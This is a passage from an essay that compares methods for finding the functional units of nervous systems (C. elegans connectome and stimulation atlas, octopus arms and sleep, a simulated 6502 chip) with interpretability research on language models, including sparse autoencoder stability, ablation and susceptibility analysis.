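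The same 2026 paper addresses the problem of seeds in the most detail. It reports on 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features in an SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the features that affect GPT-2's predictions most are mostly those that reappear across runs.

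As a set, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, even though the individual directions differed. To check that this could happen with SAEs, the researchers built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Here the plane is the real unit, and the directions an SAE picks within it are arbitrary. The researchers accept that some unstable features may have other causes.

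As a remedy, they also propose pooling the features from several runs, removing duplicates and building a new SAE from those that reappear most often. After brief further training, the new SAE rebuilt activations about as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

### Features depend on how many the researcher asks for

Even if every seed gave the same features, the result would depend on the size of the SAE. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). They compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

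To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature SAE had nothing similar.

Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of the first. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Few people would include the capital E in their concept of Einstein, and the label "Albert Einstein" doesn't show that the direction includes it. These parts may not be the final units either, because researchers also chose the size of the second SAE, which explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

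Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why large SAEs produce compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six features can describe any coloured shape using two active features, one for colour and one for shape. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so only one needs to be active. Training rewards having few active features, so the larger SAE may represent "blue square" as a single feature even though the model represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the SAE's size to suit the task. That is reasonable for steering a model, but it doesn't show which distinctions the model itself makes.

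### Comparisons with random networks

Besides comparing SAEs that differ in seed or size, researchers can compare an SAE with one that had little or nothing to learn. Heap and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs on random networks, and the features often received descriptions that scored about as well as those for trained models.

A further control suggests why. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance. A random network apparently passes on regularities already in the text, and the SAE picks these up. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models.

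Repeating the SAE training does distinguish the trained model from the random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs for a random GPT-2 had far fewer stable features than SAEs for the trained GPT-2, although many features from the random model still received high-scoring descriptions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made part of the SAE random and left the model unchanged. In one version, each feature direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Descriptions of this version's features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same type. This version also matched the fully trained SAE on a test of causal editing, in which researchers alter features to change one of a model's answers, such as which country Paris is in, without changing its other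 answers about Paris.

This is less damning than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times its length. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, and the fraction of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE. Training the directions clearly helps, but the usual scores barely distinguish an SAE with largely random directions from a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general.

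Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds should detect these partly random ones. If two of them learned the same thing from unrelated starting directions, the similarity between their features would be only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

### Does the model use the feature?

A feature can be stable and still play no part in the model's computation. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in small transformers trained on artificial languages whose generating rules they knew.

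One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "+ 3 4". To complete a sequence, the model must track how many more expressions it needs. Menon and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more was needed. They fixed this feature at its highest value, at zero and at the negative of its highest value while the model completed unfinished sequences. If the model used the feature as a counter, these changes should have made it stop too early or too late. In the four examples they show, which needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, it produced the right number every time.

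The result was the same with a simplified English grammar. A feature active only on adjectives had essentially no effect on the share of adjectives in the output or whether the sentences were grammatical. These features resemble the neurons in *Sternopygus* that respond differently to higher and lower signals but don't control the fish's frequency. The model may encode the information it uses in another direction, or in several at once.

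The type of SAE also affects what researchers find. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) tested several types on the same English grammar, and in all but one, features for different parts of speech tended to be active together. Menon and colleagues found that how they scaled the data also had a large effect. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model still produced valid English sentences 92% of the time without scaling, but less than 1% of the time when they scaled both the input and the reconstruction.

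Menon and colleagues suggest adding a training term that rewards features that have a causal effect. In their artificial languages, this often produced features that were both interpretable and causally relevant, but they regard it as a proof of concept. An effect on the output isn't sufficient evidence either. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, completely random directions still scored about 0.6, probably because a procedure that can select from tens of thousands of directions will find some combination that works, so a causal test also needs a random comparison.

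### What a component has to survive

Both lines of research lead to the same test. A researcher changes something the observer chose, such as the data, seed or context, and checks whether the component is still there.

A category that holds up across many experiments may still depend on a choice they all shared. The three camouflage categories held up partly because the experiments used similarly spaced checkerboards. Most of the evidence on SAE seeds has the same kind of limit. Paulo and Belrose kept the training text the same, as did the 2026 study with 96 SAEs, so a feature that appeared every time might still depend on that text. The 2026 study cites one remedy, training SAEs on text the model has generated, which reportedly makes different seeds agree more.

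A component that fails the test may be part of something larger that would pass. The cuttlefish's chromatophore groups changed between two transitions that began and ended with nearly the same skin patterns. Similarly, unstable SAE features changed from run to run but stayed within the same region of activation space. Researchers should look for a larger stable structure before dismissing the components as noise.

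Rare components are also more likely to fail the test. Unstable features in the 2026 study were active less than half as often as stable ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones, yet the SAEs still explained 71% of the variance. An SAE could easily miss a concept that people lack if the model seldom uses it, or find it with one seed but not with the next.

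## The worm C. elegans: wiring, perturbation and what they leave out

Researchers already know the components of the nervous system in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whereas with cuttlefish skin and SAEs they first have to work them out. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, the same ones in every animal, so biologists have given each a name. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of any animal. They based it on electron microscope images of thin slices of the worm, but biologists could not infer the worm's functions from it.

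### What the diagram leaves open

The wiring diagram shows where neurons meet at synapses and how many synapses each pair has. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, list what it leaves out. Anatomy often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, or how strongly and quickly it acts. Knowing which genes a neuron uses helps, but can also mislead. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases peptides (small chains of amino acids). Connections also grow stronger or weaker with experience and the animal's state. Neurons can also release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse.

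The wiring still matters a good deal. In *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Valencia Urbina, Cannas and Gleiser (2023) used a simulation of the worm's wiring to drive a small wheeled robot. Every simulated neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they passed a threshold. The robot backed away from obstacles, and groups of neurons fell into synchrony, as they do in real worms. Both effects disappeared when the researchers shuffled the connections, even though the shuffling preserved the overall distribution of connection numbers and strengths.

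But the researchers had to decide which simulated neurons to connect to the robot's distance sensor and which to its wheels. For the distance sensor, they chose sensory neurons that biologists already associated with avoidance. The experiment shows that the wiring can produce sensible behaviour once people supply some of the neurons' functions, but working out those functions from the wiring is harder.

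### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues measured the functions more directly. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under purple light and glow more brightly when active. They aimed a narrow beam at one neuron at a time, usually every 30 seconds, and filmed the rest of the head. They kept each flash to half a second or less so that the responses would be about as large as those an odour produces.

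Measurements from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those measured, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first. The test was strict, and many of the other pairs also did not pass a separate test for having no functional connection.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so counting the synapses between two neurons doesn't predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore used the connectome to simulate the whole network and stimulated each simulated neuron in turn. They estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit. Measured responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted a large response. But over all pairs R² was below zero, so the predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair.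 Agreement was still poor after they adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements, without adding new connections.

The simulation's other assumptions, such as how quickly neurons respond, could explain part of the mismatch but not all of it, because many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection in the measurements themselves.

The atlas also complicates some of the functions biologists had assigned to particular neurons. They had expected AVJ to promote forward movement after egg-laying, but stimulating it activated AVD, a neuron associated with backward movement. Randi and colleagues conclude that AVJ also has a role in backward movement, so the label "forward neuron" would have been at best incomplete.

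### Signals outside the wiring

To find out how much signalling bypasses the synapses, the researchers repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms can't properly release peptides and some other chemicals from the packets in which neurons store them. They had fewer functional connections than the other worms, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

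The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would have almost no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in worms without the mutation, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. These neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes to them from RID depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four worms whose wiring biologists have mapped.

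A search of the whole atlas found 53 pairs of neurons with a functional connection in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These signals were about as fast as the others, so they aren't slow changes in mood or alertness. Randi and colleagues think 53 is probably too low, since a pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them would not be counted.

The atlas was recorded in immobilised worms from an engineered strain that is sluggish even when free, crawling at 0.03 mm per second or less where ordinary worms average 0.15. Stimulating neurons one at a time also misses any effect that requires stimulating two at once. Still, the measured responses were better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm. Modellers have begun to use the atlas as a target for their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C.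 elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, stimulates simulated neurons one by one to produce a map of the same kind.

### Activity as a path

The atlas describes how each neuron affects the others. Researchers can also record nearly all the worm's neurons at once and describe their joint activity. If they record 100 neurons, the activity at any moment is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the point traces a path as the activity changes.

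Kato, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans*, recorded such paths in immobilised worms. They simplified the paths with principal component analysis, which Stephens and colleagues had used on the worm's posture. According to *Generalizable Machine Learning in Neuroscience Using Graph Neural Networks*, three dimensions captured about 65% of the variation, and the path looped in all five worms.

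The researchers needed words for the parts of the loop only at this point. Recordings from freely moving worms had shown that some neurons are active only when the animal crawls forward and others only when it reverses. Kato and colleagues used these neurons as markers to match parts of the loop to crawling forward, reversing and turning. The worms' neurons were producing commands for a sequence of movements that the worms could not make. *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales* later reported a very similar cycle in recordings of the entire nervous system, including the tail and the nerve cord.

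"Forward" and "reverse" are human categories, but researchers found the structure without using them, and the categories then had to fit it. They also leave out a lot, including about a third of the variation, which lies outside the three dimensions. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* mentions differences between the activity of paralysed and moving worms. Researchers are still looking for better ways to describe these recordings. For instance, *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity* (Rusu, Cecere and colleagues, 2026) uses hyperbolic geometry, in which space expands faster with distance than in ordinary geometry.

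Together, these studies suggest a procedure for an unfamiliar system: perturb every part, record every response, and name the functions last.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Starting with the names causes problems that are easiest to see in a system people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, whose near-twin ran the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors, so it could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

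They removed transistors from the simulation one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. If a neuroscientist found a part of a brain that seemed necessary for only one behavior, they might well name it for that behavior, much like calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor".

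Transistors form small circuits that do things like add two binary digits, and every program uses those circuits in its own way, so no transistor exists specifically to run Donkey Kong. But suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a particular instruction. Any transistor needed only for that instruction will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests a fourth game that uses the instruction too. A transistor's apparent specialty therefore depends partly on which games the experimenters chose.

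Jonas and Kording suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. The behaviour would then have matched something the chip's circuits do. But choosing such a task requires some knowledge of the chip, and neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use only one kind of computation.

Recording everything did not solve the problem either. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire, and the analyses found patterns in it but not the registers and adders that an engineering student would learn about. One analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Complete data help people find a part and show what depends on it, but people still have to find the right units, and a single transistor is too small to have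 a function worth describing.

### Removing parts of a language model

A language model resembles the chip more than the worm in that nothing bypasses its wiring. Every influence of one part on another passes through weights and activations that researchers can read. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that experimenters can record every unit of an artificial network at once, under any conditions, and alter any part of it. This is far more than they can do even in *C. elegans*. They can also run the same input twice and get the same activations, whereas the worm's responses varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed sign.

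Lindsay argues that neuroscientists should test their methods on trained networks, and sees an advantage in not knowing how the networks work. Researchers can't steer towards a known answer, as they might with the microprocessor, so they have to use their explanation to predict the result of a new experiment.

The Donkey Kong mistake is just as easy to make with transformers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. Suppose a researcher removes each head in turn and scores the model on tests of law, mathematics and programming. Some heads will probably matter only for programming, and the researcher may call them programming heads, although they might actually keep track of indentation or of anything nested inside something else.

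Removing parts one at a time can also hide what they do. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, closes nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". The eight attention heads in its first layer do overlapping work. Removing all eight together did far more damage than removing each one separately did in total, so testing heads only one at a time would have underestimated each one's role.

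Ji and colleagues got a clearer result by testing for a specific variable. Closing nested brackets correctly requires keeping a list of those still open, so the researchers looked for the directions in which the model stores that list. Removing those directions from the parts of the model that write the list lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. As with the electric fish, the test worked because the researchers could work out from the task what to look for.

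### Susceptibilities

Without a theory of the task, researchers need something closer to the worm atlas. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask how each head would respond if the training data changed slightly, for example to include a little more computer code. They call the size of this response a susceptibility, a physics term for quantities such as how strongly a material magnetises in a weak magnetic field.

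Retraining the model for every possible change would be far too expensive. Fortunately, physicists can calculate how a system responds to a small push from the way it fluctuates without one, and the same mathematics applies here. Let L be the model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and let ℓ be its loss on one particular token in one particular context. Let φ be the rise in L when only the weights of one head move away from their trained values. If the data shift by a small share h towards that token, the susceptibility is

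χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The angle brackets mean an average over many slightly altered versions of the model, with more weight on versions that predict better. The constants n and β set how much more. The right-hand side contains no change to the data. To estimate it, researchers make many small random changes to the head's weights and record how φ and ℓ − L vary together.

Suppose three such changes raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on the token "cat" in some sentence by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Then ℓ − L rises by 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the covariance is about 0.013, and χ is about −0.013. Damage to this head hurts the prediction of "cat" more than it hurts predictions in general, so the head probably helps to predict "cat". Baker and colleagues call this "expression". A positive χ suggests that the head works against predicting the token, which they call "suppression".

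Doing this for every head gives each token in context a list with one number per head. Thousands of these lists make a table much like the worm atlas, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each part that responds.

Baker and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with two layers, 16 heads and 3 million parameters. Earlier work had shown that five of its heads form an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared before, the circuit predicts "cat" after the next "the". Baker and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on each layer's susceptibilities. The main direction accounted for 95% of the variation in one layer and 99% in the other, and all heads shared it. It mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings.

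The next direction explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variation, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the other heads. The same separation appeared in four separately trained models. The method used no information about the circuit, so this is good evidence that it can find real structure. But a researcher who relied on explained variation and kept only the largest direction would have discarded the circuit.

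### A structure nobody had labelled

Recovering a known circuit doesn't show that the method can find an unknown one. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for an unknown circuit by following the same small model through training. At each stage they plotted the tokens with UMAP, a program that reduces many-dimensional data to two or three dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points together. They coloured the points by eight kinds of pattern, such as word endings, numbers and spacing.

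The colours were mixed early in training and separated later, so the arrangement reflects something the model learned and not only regularities in the text. The plot, which looks a bit like a snake, thickened as the induction circuit formed. Since a known structure had visibly changed the plot, the researchers looked for other large changes. The most obvious was a group of spacing tokens that broke away from the snake's body and later rejoined it as a kind of fin.

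The tokens in this "spacing fin" are spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. The further out a token lies, the more spaces come before it, in some cases hundreds. The average susceptibilities also shift as the number of preceding spaces grows, so the pattern doesn't depend on the plot. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to tell spaces apart and count them, perhaps using many heads at once.

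Human categories did play a part in the discovery. "Spacing" was one of the eight colours, and the fin might have been harder to notice without it. But the distinction between the fifth space in a row and the fiftieth came from the model's responses, not from that category.

The concept itself is familiar to anyone who has lined up a table by pressing the space bar. So the spacing fin shows that researchers can overlook an ordinary concept because they didn't think to search for it, which is weaker than showing that models have concepts people lack. The fin may also exist partly because this model's tokenizer left many single spaces as separate tokens. Wang and colleagues can't yet fully explain how the model does the counting.

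### Larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the search to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and used an algorithm to group tokens with similar susceptibilities. The algorithm found 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters only after they had been formed, and people then checked the labels.

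The clusters often grouped tokens by function instead of spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from those used to mark italics, while the letters h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they were variables after a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (259) matched an SAE feature from a somewhat larger model. This is encouraging because SAEs are based on activations, while susceptibilities are based on changes to weights. The other half aren't necessarily new concepts, since the algorithm put each token in only one cluster even if several patterns explained it.

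The same groups of tokens also held together, while random groups did not, when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they ran the search from scratch on the larger models, it found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model has presumably learned more patterns, so the method is probably missing many of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder with more weights and that distances become noisier with more heads. They add that nobody has demonstrated the analysis on frontier models.

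The calculation also works in reverse. *Patterning* (2026) starts from a desired change in a model's internal structure and works out which training data should produce it. Researchers can therefore test susceptibilities by intervention, and in small models the predicted changes occurred. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the technique to a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers. The model tended to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. After they reweighted its training data, its accuracy on cases where the plainer answer was better rose from 42.4% to 56.6%.

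That result shows that researchers can compute useful susceptibilities at 9 billion parameters, but not that they can discover unlabelled structure at that size. The responses they measured were losses on a benchmark, sorted into categories such as "easy" and "hard". The experimenters chose these categories, as they did the three video games. Such categories are adequate for correcting a bias that researchers already know about, but wouldn't reveal other biases.

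The random changes to the weights may also be too large, in which case the measurements describe a damaged model instead of the trained one. Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling procedure, under standard settings, moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They were estimating a related quantity rather than susceptibilities, but both depend on the same kind of sampling, and Baker and colleagues call the quality of that sampling their main limitation.

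Ji and colleagues avoided this by keeping only changes that left the predictions almost intact, much as Randi and colleagues kept their flashes weak enough to resemble an odour. With that precaution, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 heads and other components of the model by how tightly training had constrained their weights. The ranking correlated fairly well (0.64) with the damage from removing each component on artificial brackets, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

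## The octopus: testing terms borrowed from vertebrate brains

Octopus researchers usually start with terms from a century of work on mammals, such as "motor map", "REM sleep" and "spindle", whereas the worm researchers could record first and name functions afterwards. According to Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans’* (2026), octopuses and vertebrates have evolved separately for more than 600 million years, and their last common ancestor was probably a worm-like animal with a rudimentary nervous system. A term from mammals may fit the octopus because both lineages evolved the same solution, or it may only seem to fit because the observer expected it to.

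An octopus has about 500 million neurons. Roughly 50 million are in the central brain, a ring around the oesophagus, and over 100 million are in the two optic lobes behind the eyes. The rest, 300 to 350 million by most estimates, are in the arms. A nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm, and each of the hundreds of suckers has its own small cluster of neurons.

### What the parts can do alone

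A severed octopus arm still reaches, probes, grips with its suckers and recoils from harmful stimuli. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* notes that these movements resemble those of an arm on a whole animal. But severed arms deteriorate, so *Octopus ‘hypnosis’* (Gribkova, Cui and Gillette, 2025) describes a way to isolate an arm without cutting it off. The researchers hold the octopus mouth-up in a soft net until it goes still, then inject magnesium chloride at the base of one arm. This appears to block signals between the arm and the brain for about 15 minutes. Suckers on the isolated arm still extend towards or pull away from a plume of squid extract, much as suckers on the other arms do.

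Some jellyfish are even less centralised. *Jellyfish for the study of nervous system evolution and function* (Cunningham, Anderson and Weissbourd, 2024) describes *Clytia*, a transparent jellyfish with about 10,000 neurons when it is a centimetre wide. In *Clytia* and its relatives, a small wedge cut from the body keeps swimming, and other excised parts still produce their share of the animal's behaviour. Most pieces cut from a moon jellyfish stop swimming, because in its group only a few spots on the body generate the swimming rhythm.

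The nerve net of *Clytia* is structured, although it looks diffuse and biologists often described the nets of its relatives as diffuse and unstructured. When researchers destroyed one genetically defined type of neuron in *Clytia*, about 10% of the total, the animals could no longer fold the edge of the body inwards to pass food to the mouth. Recordings showed that these neurons become active together in columns that point from the edge towards the centre, and a simulation could reproduce this only if the columns were part of the wiring.

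An octopus's arm can do a lot alone, but in an intact animal it works with the central brain. OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?* reports an experiment by Tamar Gutnick and colleagues in which octopuses learned to put one arm into the correct side of a two-way maze to get food, although they could see neither the food nor the arm. The learning took place in the central brain, so the arm must have been sending it information. This counts against the claim people sometimes make that an octopus has nine brains, one in the head and one in each arm.

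### A body map, but in another place

In mammals, part of the cortex contains a rough map of the body. Stimulating one spot moves the hand, and stimulating another moves the face. The map is blurry for single fingers but clear enough to tell an arm from a leg.

Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues (2009), in *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, looked for a map of the body in the basal lobes, the highest motor centres, by electrically stimulating them in freely moving octopuses. They found no site where stimulation moved just one arm. Weak stimulation produced simple components of movement, and stronger stimulation combined these into complex movements. The components were spread over wide regions in no orderly layout. One hypothesis is that the brain sends the same command to every arm involved in an action, and each arm's own nervous system determines the details.

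These experiments don't establish that the octopus brain is incapable of mapping the body, though *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* draws that conclusion from them. Zullo and colleagues stimulated only one set of lobes, and because an electrode excites many neurons at once, this method could miss a fine-grained map.

The nerve cord in an octopus's arm has an orderly structure, although neurobiologist Robyn Crook, quoted by Scientific American, calls it "horrible grey spaghetti". *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms* (Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale, 2025) found this order by slicing the cord lengthwise. Sensory and motor neurons are mixed together in cross-section, but the lengthwise slices show neurons in columns with gaps between them, about seven and a half columns for each sucker. Nerves leave through the gaps, and nerves from neighbouring gaps go to neighbouring parts of the sucker,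 so the cord contains a map of each sucker's surface.

Olson and colleagues found that neighbouring segments of the octopus arm send nerves to different parts of the musculature, so several segments have to cooperate to cover all of it. Many robots and simulations based on the octopus instead divide the arm into identical segments, each controlling its own slice of muscle. Olson and colleagues also found that squid have clear segments in their arms and in the sucker-covered tips of their tentacles, but at best indistinct ones in the bare tentacle stalks. This suggests that segmentation is related to controlling suckers on a flexible limb. The evidence is anatomical, though, and recordings would be needed to show how the arm uses the map.

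The term "body map" therefore turned out to be useful, but researchers had first applied it to the wrong place. Someone could make the same mistake by probing a language model for a variable at the layer where another model represents it.

### Two stages of sleep

Sleep was easier to test, because biologists define it by criteria that don't depend on any particular kind of brain. A sleeping animal responds less to weak stimuli, wakes quickly if the stimulus is strong enough, and makes up for lost sleep later.

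*Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep* (Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) applied these criteria to *Octopus laqueus*, a small nocturnal octopus. By day it has quiet periods, when it lies flat and white with its eyes closed. About once an hour it has an active bout lasting about a minute, when its eyes and body twitch and its skin runs through a rapid series of patterns. Weak taps on the tank made octopuses move when they were awake, but not during quiet periods or active bouts. Stronger taps roused them. After two days without sleep, the octopuses had active bouts more often, and when researchers interrupted a bout, the next one came about 22 minutes early. The active bouts therefore count as a separately regulated stage of sleep.

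Vertebrates also alternate between two sleep stages: REM sleep, in which brain activity resembles waking, and slow-wave sleep. Brain activity in the octopus's active stage resembles waking too. Regions with strong fast activity during waking also had it during active bouts (a correlation of 0.95), though slow activity matched less closely (0.74). During the quiet stage, areas involved in learning produced bursts at 12–18 Hz lasting up to a second, similar in frequency and length to the "sleep spindles" of mammals. But Pophale and colleagues found none of the slow waves that typically sweep across large areas of the brain during slow-wave sleep in vertebrates.

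Researchers called the octopus's two sleep stages "active" and "quiet", which was a good choice. "REM" and "slow-wave" would have implied that the octopus has features that it lacks or that nobody can yet compare. For example, vertebrates' skeletal muscles go limp in REM sleep. During active bouts, octopuses don't make coordinated movements such as reaching, which may be a sign of something similar, but they have no skeleton and no equivalent muscles.

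A sleeping octopus's skin patterns raise the question of whether it dreams. Pophale and colleagues measured the patterns with the same image network that Woo and colleagues used on cuttlefish, and found about 60 dimensions of variation. The patterns closely resembled waking ones but came in no fixed order. The octopus may be refining its control of the skin or replaying waking experience, and calling the bouts dreams would assume it is replaying experience. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know whether they can change the sleeping patterns and what the patterns are for when the animal is awake.

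### Rhythms with no known match

Octopuses pull off anything attached to their bodies, so for a long time researchers could not record brain activity in octopuses that were moving about. In *Recording electrical activity from the brain of behaving octopus* (2023), Gutnick, Neef and colleagues put the recorder inside the animal. They ran wires under the skin to four electrodes in brain areas involved in learning, and recorded three octopuses for up to 12 hours each.

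Three kinds of pattern recurred in all three animals. The first was sharp single pulses, as large as some signals in the mammalian hippocampus, which has a similar arrangement of crossing fibres. The others were very slow swings lasting 15 to 45 seconds and strong oscillations at about 2 Hz that nobody had reported before. According to a statement from the University of Göttingen (2023), the slow, strong oscillations don't resemble any known pattern and their function is unclear.

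The 2 Hz oscillation is recurrent and uninterpreted by the criteria of Pierucci and colleagues, but nobody has intervened on it to see what changes, so it does not yet show an alien kind of thought. Gutnick and colleagues found no robust link between any of the patterns and behaviour. They note that removing these brain areas impairs the consolidation of new memories much more than it impairs general behaviour. Their octopuses were resting, crawling and exploring a home tank, so they propose recording during a visual learning task. Four large electrodes may also have averaged away finer signals. Pophale and colleagues, who used probes with many recording sites on a different species, did find clear differences between waking and sleep in the same brain system.

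Recordings from the arm are easier to connect with behaviour. In *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement*, Gedela, Radawiec and colleagues (2025) inserted 16 fine electrodes into the nerve cords of arms from seven octopuses. The arms had been cut off, despite the "in vivo" in the title. The researchers stimulated each arm in one of three places and trained classifiers on the resulting nerve impulses. The number of impulses in the first 100 milliseconds helped to predict the arm's response. The highest accuracy was 88.64% for whether the arm moved and 75.45% for whether it moved sideways or curled as if to grasp.

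These classifiers are probes for categories that people chose, such as "sideways" and "curl", and the cord may group movements differently. Gedela and colleagues also ran an algorithm that extracts patterns of motion from the videos without labels, which is a better start for finding the arm's own categories.

### Two opposite errors

Psychologists have argued about borrowed terms since at least 1894, when C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would be enough. This rule, now called Morgan's canon, guards against anthropomorphism, the mistake of attributing human traits to animals that lack them.

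The opposite mistake is to deny a trait the animal has. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss call this anthropectomy in *Anthropomorphism, Anthropectomy, and the Null Hypothesis* (2014), and they object to treating it as the safer error. Octopus sleep supports their objection, because a researcher who refused to speak of sleep in an animal without a cortex would have missed a real similarity.

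Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022), in *Refocusing Neuroscience*, want to avoid the choice by organising the field around complex natural behaviour instead of mental categories such as attention, memory and emotion. The work on electric fish supports this approach, but behaviours need names too, and "jamming avoidance" was a human guess about purpose. The proposal also makes species harder to compare, since a comparison needs some shared term. Gilles Laurent, who studies cuttlefish, suggested to Scientific American that researchers may have to identify the computation before they find the parallels. That seems to me a good working rule for naming, because "compares timing at two patches of skin" carries over between species better than "attention" does.

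AI researchers face the same choice when they borrow human terms, for example when they apply global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, to Anthropic's model Claude. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways to underrate a model. One is to overlook an incidental reason that a competent model fails, such as having no room to write down intermediate steps when adding long numbers. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a strategy as not genuinely competent because people don't use it.

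### Signature testing

Suppose a crow reliably picks the larger of two piles of seeds. It may be counting the seeds or estimating their number, and its success doesn't show which. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) calls this the many-to-one mapping problem, because many processes can produce one behaviour. The paper recommends looking for a signature, the pattern of errors, limits and biases that a particular process would produce, instead of asking whether an animal succeeds.

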